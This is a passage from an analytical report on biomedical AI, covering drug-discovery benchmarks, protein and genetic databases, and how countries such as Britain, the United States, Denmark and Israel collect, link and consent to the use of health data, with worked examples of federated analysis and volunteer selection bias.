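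So far, large models have had trouble beating very simple ones at predicting the effects of altering genes. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five *foundation models* (large models trained on general data and then adapted) and two other deep-learning models. None outperformed the simple baselines, whether the experiment altered one gene or two. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Pfizer researchers Wong, Hill and Moccia (May 2025) also presented a simple method that beat the leading deep-learning model.

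*Systema* tests a simple baseline of this kind, which predicts the average of all the altered cells in the training data for any gene nobody has altered before. Across ten datasets, this baseline did about as well as three established methods. A likely reason is that many alterations disturb a cell in similar ways, for instance by slowing its growth, so the average captures much of the change without using any information about the gene.

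How well foundation models appear to perform depends partly on how researchers measure performance. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer comparisons in which these models do better on some measures, and says "the jury is still out". Even on a favorable reading, the models have improved far less with size than chatbots did, and about a thousand altered genes is too few examples to learn from.

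Biohub is trying to fix this with its $500 million Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to build predictive models of cells, disease and eventually whole-body physiology (traeai, 2026). Biohub also runs one of the three large protein collections in the table. Founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, it hired EvolutionaryScale's team that developed the ESM models, as Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) describes. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* covers the European collection.

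| Collection | Contents | Who runs it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Over 250,000 measured structures, July 2026 | Centres in the United States, Europe, Japan and China | Free, no restrictions |
| AlphaFold Database | Structures predicted by AlphaFold | European Bioinformatics Institute (Britain) with Google DeepMind | Free |
| ESM Atlas | 6.8 billion proteins and 1.1 billion predicted structures, May 2026 | Biohub (United States) | Free |

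The United States pays for much of this public data, but researchers in Shanghai can download the same files as researchers in Boston. For example, researchers at the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University used 939 million proteins to study how protein language models scale, in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues). Funding such collections gives the United States prestige, trained staff and a head start, but not exclusive access to the data.

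### General-purpose models in drug research

Advocates of computing power expect general-purpose models to make up for a lack of private biological data. In 2026 developers measured the models' progress.

OpenAI published MedChemBench on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* that it contains 99 problems from 117 papers and patents. Each problem recreates a decision in a real drug project. The model gets the target protein, the compounds chemists have tried and some of the results, and must interpret this data or choose the next step. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model as recently as August, earned 58.2%.

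Scores on individual tasks varied widely around the average. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.4% on working out molecular structures but earned only about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting their measured properties. One structure problem required a molecule with a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra got it right all ten times, while GPT-5.6 Sol drew a ring of 15 and failed every time.

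A harder problem involved three compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer. The model had to predict how strongly each one works inside cells, how easily it crosses cell barriers and how fast liver enzymes break it down. In experiments, one compound worked at a lower dose, while another crossed barriers more easily and lasted longer. A chemist has to choose between such advantages and needs experimental measurements to do so.

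OpenAI acknowledges that some of the published results may have been in the models' training data, and that the scores don't show whether a model can discover a drug. In September Vellum, an AI software company, listed scores of 49.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal OpenAI test of the same name. In November the two models scored 83.3% and 58.2%. OpenAI presumably changed the questions, the marking or the settings, so the size of the recent jump is uncertain.

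Vellum also lists results on GeneBench Pro, which tests whether an AI agent can analyse ambiguous genetic data in several stages, and on LifeSciBench, a broader life-science test. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a stricter test of 97 complete research tasks in fields from chemistry to medical imaging. For each task, an agent had to deliver code, data and a written report that agreed with one another, and it failed if it missed any requirement.

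| Test | Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.5% | November 2026 |
| LifeSciBench | GPT-6 Astra | 60.3% | September 2026 |
| GeneBench Pro | GPT-6 Astra | 37.8% | September 2026 |
| Complete research tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.6% | August 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% on GeneBench Pro and its successor scored about 9 points higher, although the two were almost level on LifeSciBench. The gain did not require a national pool of patient records. This is the best evidence for the view that computing power decides the lead, but the tests measure steps in research, and no new medicine has yet come out of them.

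In drug projects, the models have more than public text to work with. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, which is specialised for the life sciences, connects to over 50 scientific databases, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and the company's own programmes on rare childhood muscular dystrophies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reports that Claude helped scientists shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70% while raising cell activity tenfold. The partners supplied cells, tests and experienced chemists, so it's hard to tell how much of the result came from the model.

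Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have more computing power than almost anyone, but their behaviour suggests that they are short of experimental data. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, citing The Information, reported in late November 2026 that all three were asking biotechnology firms for drug data, and that Anthropic had opened a laboratory in San Francisco in the spring. In July, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026) argued that large drug companies may gain most from AI because they hold years of unpublished experiments and trials, above all the failures. Published papers mostly describe what worked, so a model trained only on public text rarely learns which ideas chemists have already tried and dropped.

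That scarce data belongs to companies, many of which operate in several countries. A health ministry that pooled every hospital record would still not have it. Trials will still take years. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the chief executive of Novartis expects AI to shorten drug development only from 12 years to 8 within a decade.

### How population genetics points to drug targets

Large populations are most useful to drug discovery for choosing targets. If people born with a gene that works less well than usual get a disease less often and are otherwise healthy, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may protect other people too. People with faulty copies of the gene PCSK9, for example, have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and companies now sell drugs that block its protein.

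Only about 10% of drug programmes that reach human trials end in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated that programmes whose targets have genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The ratio rose with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene, but the genetic variant's effect size and frequency made little difference. This favours large cohorts, because a variant with a tiny effect, detectable only in a very large genome-wide association study, may point to as good a target as one with a large effect.

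An earlier analysis, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019), also found that genetic support was associated with more than double the chance of approval when the responsible gene was clear. For diseases caused by a single gene, the link held in later trial results. This makes it less likely that the link arose because researchers gathered genetic evidence for drugs that already worked.

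In October 2026 the researchers who built *ct-validation*, an open system for such tests, repeated Minikel and colleagues' calculation and got a ratio of 2.63. Replacing the genetic evidence with data from public databases left the ratio almost unchanged at 2.65. Replacing only the commercial list of trials with a combination of public lists lowered it to 1.60, and using public data for both lowered it to 1.52. However, one carefully checked public list of drugs gave 2.92. The benefit appeared in every version, but its size depends heavily on which trials researchers count.

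The result with public genetic data matters more for the rivalry between countries, because companies without a national biobank can improve their odds just as much. A country with an exceptional cohort has an exclusive advantage only in the data it has not yet released, and only if its scientists can work out which gene a variant acts through. That step takes laboratory experiments, or models such as AlphaGenome trained on their results.

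## How countries collect and link health data

A company that wants to train a model on a country's health data needs to know how many people the data cover, how many of them have had their DNA read, how completely the records follow each person, and who may use the data and how soon. A country can do very well on one of these and badly on another. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) treats about 68 million people, and researchers have shown they can study all of them together, according to the Usher Institute's *Government allocates £600m to launch Health Data Research Service*. But the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), which the government set up in 2025 to give researchers one place to apply, had not yet built its access point in June 2026. All of Us, an American research programme, covers about a ninetieth as many people, and in 2024 it reported that researchers typically got access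 about a day after registering.

The table compares the main collections. The newest figures come from Our Future Health's *Release 14* (2026), the All of Us Research Program's *All of Us Genomics & Multi-omics Quality Report* (2026) and Epic's *Cosmos*. "Genotyped" means tested with a DNA chip, and "sequenced" means the whole genome was sequenced.

| Collection | People covered | People with DNA data | Records linked over time | Who may use it, and how soon |
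|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: UK Biobank | 500,000 volunteers | 490,640 sequenced (2025) | Hospital, cancer and death records; English GP records authorised in February 2026 | Approved researchers worldwide; closed to new projects in 2026, reopening planned for late in the year |
| UK: Our Future Health | 2.02 million volunteers (May 2026) | 755,000 genotyped | Hospital, pharmacy, cancer or death records for 1.67 million | Approved researchers in accepted countries; 2 weeks to register, then up to 60 days |
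| UK: Genomics England | About 85,000 patients and relatives (2018), more since | 100,000 genomes (2018), more since | Hospital, cancer and death records | Approved academics and companies, in a secure environment |
| UK: NHS records | 68 million | Not part of the core records | GP, hospital, prescription and death records, mostly in separate systems | Approved researchers; often months or years |
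| US: All of Us | 747,000 volunteers (June 2026) | 535,662 sequenced | Medical records for nearly 482,000 | Registered researchers; about a day (2024) |
| US: Million Veteran Program | Over 1 million veterans (2023) | About 636,000 genotyped (2024) | Records of the veterans' health system | Mainly that system's own researchers |
| US: Epic Cosmos | 310 million patients (2026) | Variants recorded for some patients | One history per patient across member hospitals | Contributing health systems only |
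| Denmark | Everyone, 6 million | Separate studies | Hospital stays since 1977 | Researchers at approved Danish institutions |
| Finland | Everyone, 5.6 million | About 500,000 genotyped in FinnGen (2023) | Hospital stays since 1969 | Researchers with a permit from a national authority |
| Estonia | Everyone, 1.4 million | Over 210,000 genotyped (2022) | National electronic records since 2008 | Approved researchers |
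| Iceland | Everyone, 390,000 | 57,933 sequenced (2023) | Health registers and family trees | deCODE Genetics, owned by the US company Amgen, and its partners |
| EU: European Health Data Space | About 450 million | From March 2031 | From March 2029 | Anyone with a permit; 3 to 6 months for a decision |
| Japan | Nearly everyone, 124 million, in insurance claims | About 270,000 patients in BioBank Japan | Claims since 2009 | Approved researchers |
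| Israel | Everyone, through four health funds | National project aiming for 100,000 | Two decades or more in the largest fund | Mainly through the funds' own research institutes |

### One number for life

Denmark has given every resident a ten-digit personal number since 1968, and hospitals, pharmacies, tax offices, schools and the register of deaths all use it. To study whether people with diabetes are more likely to develop dementia, a researcher requests data on everyone with a diabetes code in the hospital register. A state agency uses their personal numbers to find their prescriptions, later diagnoses and dates of death in the other registers. It then replaces each number with a random study code and puts the joined table on a server. The researcher logs in from an approved Danish institution, runs the analysis on the server and exports only summary results.

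Without a shared ID number, staff have to match people by name, date of birth and address, and they lose some people each time they link another dataset. In a hypothetical case where each match succeeds for 97% of people, only 86% would have a complete history after five links. Our Future Health, a British volunteer programme, had matched 1,690,704 of its 2,022,814 participants (84%) to an NHS number by May 2026, though some of the rest may be missing for reasons other than failed matching.

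Finland added DNA to the same design. FinnGen, which began in 2017, took samples from hospital biobanks and blood donors and used each person's identity code to link the genetic data to decades of hospital and medicine-purchase records. Drug companies paid much of the cost and see the GWAS results about a year before the project publishes them. Foreign companies can use the published results to build polygenic scores without seeing any individual's records.

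National registers cover nearly everyone but record little about each person. They contain the data the health system needed for billing or counting cases, so blood pressure, smoking and scan results are mostly missing. Nordic populations are also small, and combining patient data from Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland to study an uncommon disease requires separate permits under each country's laws.

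Israel has linked records without a central register. Every resident belongs to one of four non-profit health funds, and the largest, Clalit, insures about half the population, runs hospitals and clinics, and keeps the records of both. In early 2021 its researchers compared about 600,000 people who had received the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine with the same number who had not. They needed nothing from other institutions and published the results on 24 February, 23 days after the last data came in.

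### Volunteers measured in depth

A volunteer biobank collects data from people who agree to take part, including measurements that no hospital would record for a healthy person. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited participants aged 40 to 69. It has their blood samples, answers to long questionnaires and, for 100,000 of them, readings from a wrist-worn movement sensor. The Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide UK Biobank* (2020) reports that about 40,000 participants had undergone scans of the brain, heart, abdomen and bones, out of a target of 100,000.

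Detailed measurements are expensive, so each added kind covers fewer people. All of Us released data on more than 747,000 participants in June 2026. The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) reports that the data include 535,000 genomes and nearly 482,000 medical records. The All of Us Research Program lists protein measurements for 9,969 participants and gene activity measurements for 8,980. A model that needs DNA, medical records and proteins from the same people can therefore learn from at most about 10,000 of the 747,000. The release came as the programme's budget fell by 72%, so its lead over other biobanks depends on continued funding from Congress.

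Our Future Health recruits many people but reads only a small part of each person's genome. Over 2.5 million people had registered by 2026, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *New study charts health of nearly 2 million UK adults*, making it about five times the size of UK Biobank. The programme uses a cheap chip that reads 686,416 variants per person, then imputes about 159.6 million using 200,000 whole genomes from UK Biobank as the reference. The chip therefore reads fewer than one in 200 of the variants in the final dataset. A country with only chip data would need to borrow or build a reference like this.

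Volunteers also differ from the general population. Only about one in 18 people invited to join UK Biobank took part, and they were healthier and better off than the average Briton. A model trained on them can rank people by risk well and still underestimate how many patients in an ordinary clinic will fall ill. Registers and hospital records don't rely on volunteers, which is one reason to link them to biobanks.

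### Twelve years for the family doctor's records

UK Biobank's attempt to get its participants' GP records shows how long linkage can take when many bodies control the data. All of its volunteers had agreed to the use of their medical records, and UK Biobank received their hospital data. But in England, each of about 6,000 GP practices was legally responsible for its own patients' records and could be liable if something went wrong. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) contrasts this with Scotland and Wales, which had a central route.

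In July 2024 UK Biobank's chief scientist, Naomi Allen, told the *Observer* that it had been trying to get access to participants' GP data "for a decade now" and had "got nowhere", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank will be able to access participants' GP data*. The health secretary promised that autumn to fix the problem. On 10 February 2026 the government published a legal notice that lets NHS England share coded GP data with UK Biobank and similar studies. UK Biobank says this removes "the responsibility and liability from thousands of GPs". The change also covers consenting participants in Our Future Health and Genomics England, according to HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026).

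The GP records have not yet reached researchers. UK Biobank closed its analysis platform in 2026 after a data incident, and in July it said in *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) that it expected the next release in the first half of 2027. If that release includes the GP records, researchers will have waited about 12 or 13 years since the first attempts. In 2020, an ordinary application for data that UK Biobank already held took about 19 weeks if everything went smoothly. The closure also disrupted existing projects. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced phased access from September, but users were still asking for news on 14 September, and in December the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) described a staged reopening.

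The GP records are very useful to model developers. UK Biobank's managers expect them to double the number of recorded cases of conditions that family doctors usually handle, such as arthritis and dementia. If UK Biobank knew of 10,000 patients with a disease instead of 5,000, the effective sample size would roughly double to 39,200. Under the earlier assumptions for a disease that affects 1% of people, the polygenic score's R² would then rise from about 0.12 to 0.19. Without the GP records, UK Biobank would have to recruit and sequence another 500,000 people to get the same improvement, assuming that GPs' diagnoses are as accurate as hospitals'.

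### A private pool that members pay for in data

Hospitals that use Epic's software have systems with the same basic structure, so Epic can combine their records with far less translation than a government would need for hospitals that bought from different suppliers. A hospital group that joins Cosmos, Epic's data pool, agrees to contribute its patients' records. Epic removes the identifying details and merges each person's records. The members elect a council from among themselves to govern the pool, as Waxler and colleagues describe.

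Only health systems that contribute data may use Cosmos or the tools built on it, and these tools are useful enough to attract more members. One shows a doctor how similar patients responded to each treatment the doctor is considering. Another, Look-Alikes, helps a doctor with a puzzling case find colleagues elsewhere who have treated a similar patient. In 2026 Epic counted 2,358 hospitals, 52,500 clinics and 310 million patients in Cosmos, plus 259 research papers by people at 71 organisations.

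No law required the creation of Cosmos, which covers 310 million patients, almost as many people as live in the United States. But some of those patients have probably died, and others may have visited a member hospital only once. Waxler and colleagues trained Comet on the records of 118 million of them, whose histories began in 2012 at the earliest, while Danish hospital records go back 35 years further. Cosmos includes genetic variants where a hospital has recorded them, but it has no systematic DNA data, so it can't replace a biobank for GWAS.

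Access to the pool matters most for national advantage. Staff from Epic, Microsoft and Yale trained Comet on Cosmos. An American start-up with a better method and plenty of computing power has no right to train on Cosmos, and neither does a university whose hospital uses other software. The United States may therefore have the best pool of patient records in any democracy but only a handful of organisations that can build models on it.

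### Sending the computation to the data

If records can't leave a hospital or a country, researchers can send the analysis to the records, a method called *federated analysis*. Each site runs the same program on its own data and returns only summary results, which a coordinator combines.

For a GWAS, this costs almost nothing in accuracy. Each country estimates a variant's effect, *b*, and the standard error of that estimate, SE. The coordinator gives each estimate a weight of *w* = 1/SE² and takes the weighted average:

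combined effect = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂) / (w₁ + w₂), with a standard error of 1/√(w₁ + w₂)

Suppose a small country estimates a genetic variant's effect at 0.10 with an error of 0.04, and a larger one estimates it at 0.06 with an error of 0.02. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared error gives weights of 625 and 2,500. The combined effect is 0.068 with an error of 0.018, which is smaller than either country's own. The countries need to share only two numbers per variant, the effect and its error. Most of the large disease GWAS that Henches and colleagues analysed combined cohorts in roughly this way, so rivalry over genomes has always existed alongside a great deal of cooperation.

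Training a model on patient records this way takes many rounds. In each round, the coordinator sends the current model to every site, each site trains it for a while on its own patients, and the coordinator averages the adjusted parameters to make the next version. The largest Comet model has 1 billion parameters, or about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training a model that size over 1,000 rounds with 11 sites (England has 11 regional secure data environments) would involve transferring about 88 terabytes, which is easy to move between data centres. The computation isn't a great obstacle either. Training the largest Comet took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about six days if every site had eight modern AI chips, each sustaining 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

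To train a shared model, every site needs AI chips inside its secure environment, where researchers have mostly needed ordinary servers for statistics. Each site must also translate its codes into a common system. In the match between Stanford's and New York's records, a model could read only a quarter of the rows, which gives an idea of how hard that is. Each round of training has to wait for the slowest site. If patients differ greatly between sites, the local versions of the model drift apart and averaging them works less well. An outsider can sometimes reconstruct training records from a model's updates, so cautious sites add random noise, which reduces accuracy.

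People also have to check what leaves each site. Melanie Ivarsson, the chief executive of HDRS, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry that staff still do this largely by hand, and that she wanted to test whether software could do it. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, an English system that HDRS now funds, write their programs using made-up patient data, and the system then runs them on real GP records that the researchers never see. This protects patients well but makes odd results difficult to investigate.

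Federated analysis also does little for linkage. It works when each site holds records on different people. If a woman's GP record is in one place and her hospital record in another, researchers can't learn how the first predicts the second until someone links them. Lord Patel asked the HDRS leaders how they would handle a project that needed both core NHS data and data from UK Biobank or Genomics England. Ivarsson answered that HDRS would work with those groups to create a secure environment for the combined data. So although HDRS has decided against building one national database, it still expects to combine records for individual projects.

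### The European timetable

The European Union is trying to give its 27 member countries common rules for using each other's health data. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force on 26 March 2025. Under the dates adopted then, the European Commission has until March 2027 to settle much of the technical detail. From March 2029, hospitals and other data holders must make most kinds of data, including electronic health records, available for research. Genomic data follow in March 2031, and countries outside the EU can apply to join the research network from March 2034.

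Each member state will have a public body that issues permits; Finland already has a similar one. The regulation explicitly allows companies to train and test AI on the data, and patients may opt out. A permit body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. Data holders then have up to three months to deliver the data, and they can also extend that deadline. A developer might wait six months or more after applying, and longer if they need data from several countries, since one country's body does not have to accept another's decision. Researchers will work in secure environments and take away only anonymous results.

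In principle, this will open records on about 450 million people, more than Cosmos covers, to a much wider group of users. But while Finland and Denmark can join a person's records almost immediately, other countries have hospitals with incompatible systems and no shared identifier. For the rest of this decade, European companies will therefore find the best linked records in member states that organised their registers decades ago.

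### Size, depth and the ability to pool

The ranking of countries depends on the measure. Cosmos covers the most people in a single pool. All of Us has the most whole genomes linked to medical records, though only modestly more than UK Biobank, and the Nordic registers have the longest and most complete histories. Better coverage of the genome now promises to improve gene-based prediction of common diseases more than larger studies do, which favours All of Us and UK Biobank over a programme that genotypes millions. Cosmos shows that size helps models trained on patient histories, but its histories would be more useful with decades of follow-up and scan results.

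Detailed health data of several kinds on the same people are the scarcest, and money and consent limit their collection more than population size does. Britain has about a fifth of the population of the United States, yet UK Biobank has nearly as many sequenced participants as the American All of Us program. Estonia has genotyped about a fifth of its adults.

Democracies can pool health data, as Denmark did by law half a century ago, Israel did through its insurers and the United States did through a software company. Britain has found it harder than these three, even though one public service pays for nearly everyone's care. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (6 December 2026) announced £7.2 million for 11 linkage projects, one of which will join 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records, and acknowledged that most NHS data remain in separate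 systems. Nicola Blackwood, who chairs HDRS, told the Lords that companies needing to combine several kinds of data must currently sign contracts across the health system, and that the delays make Britain less attractive despite the quality of its data.

HDRS hopes to cut the wait for data access from "years or months to weeks". It will not build a single store of everyone's records, partly because the public distrusts the idea and partly because, Blackwood said, newer technology makes one unnecessary. NHS England's plan, *Health Data Research Service*, promised the first services by the end of 2026. Our Future Health already decides on access requests faster than most holders of NHS data. Its *Apply to access the data* page, updated in October 2026, promises an answer on registration within two weeks and on a study within 60 days. Researchers then pay a fee and work in its secure environment.

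The number of separate bodies that can refuse to share data explains these differences better than political systems do. Danish researchers apply to one or two agencies, and Clalit's researchers worked inside the institution that held the records. Epic had to persuade 310 health systems, and gave each of them a reason to agree. English GP practices carried the legal risk of sharing data and got little in return, and moving that risk to NHS England required a change in the law.

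## Consent rules and what they do to the data

Patients, like GP practices, can withhold records, and how many do so depends largely on whether they have to opt in or opt out. Studies that can include only volunteers end up with a small group who are healthier than average, while those that can include everyone who doesn't object keep most of the population, at least while people trust the institutions that hold their records.

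### Five kinds of permission

Under *consent to a single study*, a person agrees to one project with a stated purpose, and researchers who want to use the data for something else usually have to ask again. Most drug trials work this way. About 44,000 people each consented to join Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine trial in 2020. A few months later, Clalit's researchers compared the records of 1.2 million Israelis to see how well the vaccine worked. They did not ask for consent because the fund's ethics board had waived the requirement.

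*Broad consent* is a single agreement to future research of kinds not yet specified. UK Biobank's volunteers gave it when they joined, so researchers could train Delphi-2M on their disease histories in 2025 without contacting them again. The agreement also covers researchers abroad. In April 2025, after the *Guardian* reported that Chinese scientists could apply to use the volunteers' GP records, Nicola Perrin, a member of UK Biobank's board, defended the policy in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to China being approved to access UK Biobank GP records*, saying participants "understand that it is used by researchers around the world". However, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, a 2026 editorial by Rocher and Morley, cites an academic argument that the consent documents and leaflets left people uninformed about the risks.

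*Continuing consent*, which researchers usually call dynamic consent, lets participants change their choices at any time through an online account. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, has worked this way since 2011 and recruited more than 13,000 adults. They can decide, for instance, whether to hear about findings that affect their health.

Under an *opt-out*, researchers may use the data unless the person objects. England's national data opt-out, which began on 25 May 2018, lets patients stop the health service from sharing their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care. It does not apply to anonymous information (Hutchings, 2023, *Questions of trust?*). The official exceptions, listed in UKHSA's *Approval standards and guidelines*, also include projects that the health secretary has exempted and people who have consented to a specific use, so a UK Biobank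 volunteer who opts out nationally stays in UK Biobank. Patients can also lodge a separate objection with their GP, which stops identifiable records from leaving the practice for research.

The last kind is *use authorised by law*, which does not require consent. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* describes a German example, Saxony's cancer registry. Doctors must report every cancer they diagnose. Patients may object, but an objection only restricts the use of data that directly identify them. The registry still collects the case and analyses it under a code.

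American law also allows some health records to be used without consent. HIPAA, the federal privacy rule for hospitals, doctors and health insurers, protects only records that can identify someone. An organisation can make records exempt by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most of the ZIP code, or by having a statistical expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. It may then share or sell the records without asking the patients, who have no right under the rule to object, so a company building a commercial pool of American records needs the hospitals' agreement but not the patients'.

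British law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. Rocher and Morley point out that data are still personal, whatever has been removed, if someone could identify a person by combining the data with public sources. They cite a 2026 case in which the *Guardian* used two easily known facts to pick out one UK Biobank participant in a leaked file.

### How many people each rule leaves in the data

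The table compares five cases. Two come from *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of 15 studies in which researchers wanted to reuse patients' existing records.

| Who could take part | What taking part required | Share included |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million people invited to UK Biobank, 2006–2010 | Travelling to a centre, giving samples, answering long questionnaires | 5.5% |
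| 72,418 patients in studies with opt-in consent | Saying yes | 84% |
| Australians eligible for My Health Record, January 2019 | Nothing | 90.1% |
| Patients in England, May 2026 | Nothing | 94.4% |
| 2,463 patients in one opt-out study | Nothing | 96.8% |

The gap between 5.5% and 84% probably has more to do with effort than with consent. Both groups had to agree, but UK Biobank's volunteers also had to give up part of a day. When researchers want only existing records, most people agree. Asking them first loses perhaps one patient in eight compared with an opt-out, though that estimate rests on a single small opt-out study.

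The English figure comes from Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, which gives an opt-out rate of 5.62% on 31 May 2026. Australia's rate was higher, but people there were opting out of My Health Record, an online record that doctors use in treating patients, so they would have no such record at all. iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record* reports that 2,517,921 of 25,459,544 eligible people had opted out by the deadline. About 1.4 million of them did so during a three-month extension, according to SBS's *My Health opt-outs jump to 2.5 million*. The extension more than doubled the rate because it gave people more time while the scheme was constantly in the news.

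The European Health Data Space legally requires hospitals and other data holders to share data, as *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* explains, but patients may opt out at any time without giving a reason and may opt back in. Member states can still let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out for certain purposes, such as protecting public health. Nobody knows the opt-out rate yet, because research access doesn't start until March 2029. At England's rate, about 25 million of the EU's 450 million people would opt out, and at Australia's, about 45 million.

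Patients' objections keep far fewer records from researchers than other obstacles do. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British government service that supplies GP records to researchers, collects them from about a third of practices. According to Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, its licence and fees can support at most 35% of the population, and it has signed up 402 English practices whose data it can't use because of technical problems with their software. If no patients objected, it would have about 6% more patients in England, whereas fixing the funding and the software could nearly triple its coverage.

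But England's opt-out rate is low partly because patients do not know how the system works. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of 1,279 British adults in May 2026, 27% thought they had already opted out, nearly five times the true rate in England, and another 36% did not know that they could. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, argues that a public awareness campaign might raise the opt-out rate towards the share of people who think they have already opted out.

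### How volunteers distort a cohort

Low participation makes a cohort smaller, and it can also make its results wrong if the people who joined differ from those who didn't. This error is called *selection bias*.

Suppose researchers invite a million people, of whom 10% have a disease. One in ten of the healthy people joins, but the sick are half as likely to, so only one in twenty of them does. The cohort then has 90,000 healthy people and 5,000 sick ones, and 5,000 out of 95,000 is 5.3%. If *p* is the true share of people with the disease and *r* is how likely they are to join compared with everyone else, the cohort shows:

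pr / (pr + 1 − p)

The formula does not include the overall response rate. If the researchers sent ten times as many invitations, their cohort would be ten times as large, with the same 5.3%.

Selection can also create links that don't exist. Suppose that 10% of the million work nights and that night workers are no more likely than others to have the disease. People who are ill or work nights join at half the normal rate, and people who are both also join at half the rate, because a second reason to stay away has no further effect. The cohort then has 500 ill people among 5,000 night workers, or 10%, and 4,500 ill people among 85,500 others, or 5.3%. Night work appears to nearly double the risk of the disease, though the two are unrelated. If each reason instead halved the rate separately, so that ill night workers joined at a quarter of the normal rate, the false link would disappear. Researchers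 rarely know which pattern applies, since they have no data on the people who didn't join.

The 2011 census, which 95% of people answered, supplied some of the missing data for UK Biobank. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 491,268 participants with 687,491 people of the same ages and areas in the census. In the census group, 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% in UK Biobank. By the formula, people in poor health were about 45% as likely to join as everyone else, which is close to the invented example. Participants were also more likely to own their homes (90% against 74%) and to be white (95% against 89%).

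Van Alten and colleagues then checked 21 associations between pairs of characteristics, such as having a job and being in good health. All 21 were wrong to some degree in UK Biobank, and a few were reversed. For example, older participants reported poor health slightly less often than younger ones, while the census showed the opposite.

Reweighting corrects much of this bias. If one in 50 invited people of some type joined, each participant of that type counts as 50 people; if one in ten joined, each counts as ten. Van Alten and colleagues estimated such weights from ten characteristics that UK Biobank shares with the census, including education, housing and health. The weights removed 87% of the bias on average. Weighting also raised the estimated death rate of people who took no exercise from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of people who exercised more than 7.5 hours a week.

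Weighting reduces precision because the answer then depends heavily on a few people. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. (This differs from the effective sample size used for disease studies.) If half of 100 participants are weighted 50 and half are weighted 10, the result is 69, so the 100 provide about as much information as 69 people drawn at random. For UK Biobank, van Alten and colleagues found that the 491,268 participants were equivalent to about 157,000, or 32%. By the earlier formula for polygenic scores, a fall from 491,268 to 157,000 people would lower R² from 0.40 to about 0.28 for a trait with h² = 0.5. Researchers who only want to rank people by risk therefore have reason to accept some bias and skip the weights.

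Volunteer bias also affects genetic results. In UK Biobank and among 23andMe's customers, men and women differ in how often they carry variants outside the sex chromosomes, so sex looks partly heritable through those variants. No known mechanism would cause this difference in the general population. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* attributes it to genetic influences on volunteering that differ between men and women, since the pattern doesn't appear in cohorts that enrol people more passively. Reweighting to correct for volunteer bias raised the estimated effects of variants and heritability of traits, which suggests that a cohort of healthy volunteers understates both.

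Opt-outs cause the same kind of bias on a much smaller scale. If 5% of the healthy and 10% of the sick among the same million people opt out, the overall rate is 5.5%, close to England's, and 9.5% of the people left in the records have the disease instead of 10%. That error is about a tenth of the one in the volunteer cohort, even though the sick were twice as likely to opt out.

Tazare, Henderson and colleagues are more worried in *NHS national data opt-outs* (2024). In June 2021, English opt-out rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, and from 1.4% of young children to 6.4% of people in their thirties, with no clear relation to poverty. Because opting out removes the records, nobody can check whether the people who left had more of some illness. The effect of having fewer records is easier to calculate. In a hypothetical study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting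 a 22% rise in a rare cancer, losing 5% of the records at random lowers that chance to 78%, and losing 20% lowers it to 71%. medConfidential replies that researchers always describe the damage hypothetically and have never published an example. Its officials and campaigners have an interest in playing down the harm, but the calculation supports them at the present opt-out rate.

### Two failed plans for English GP records

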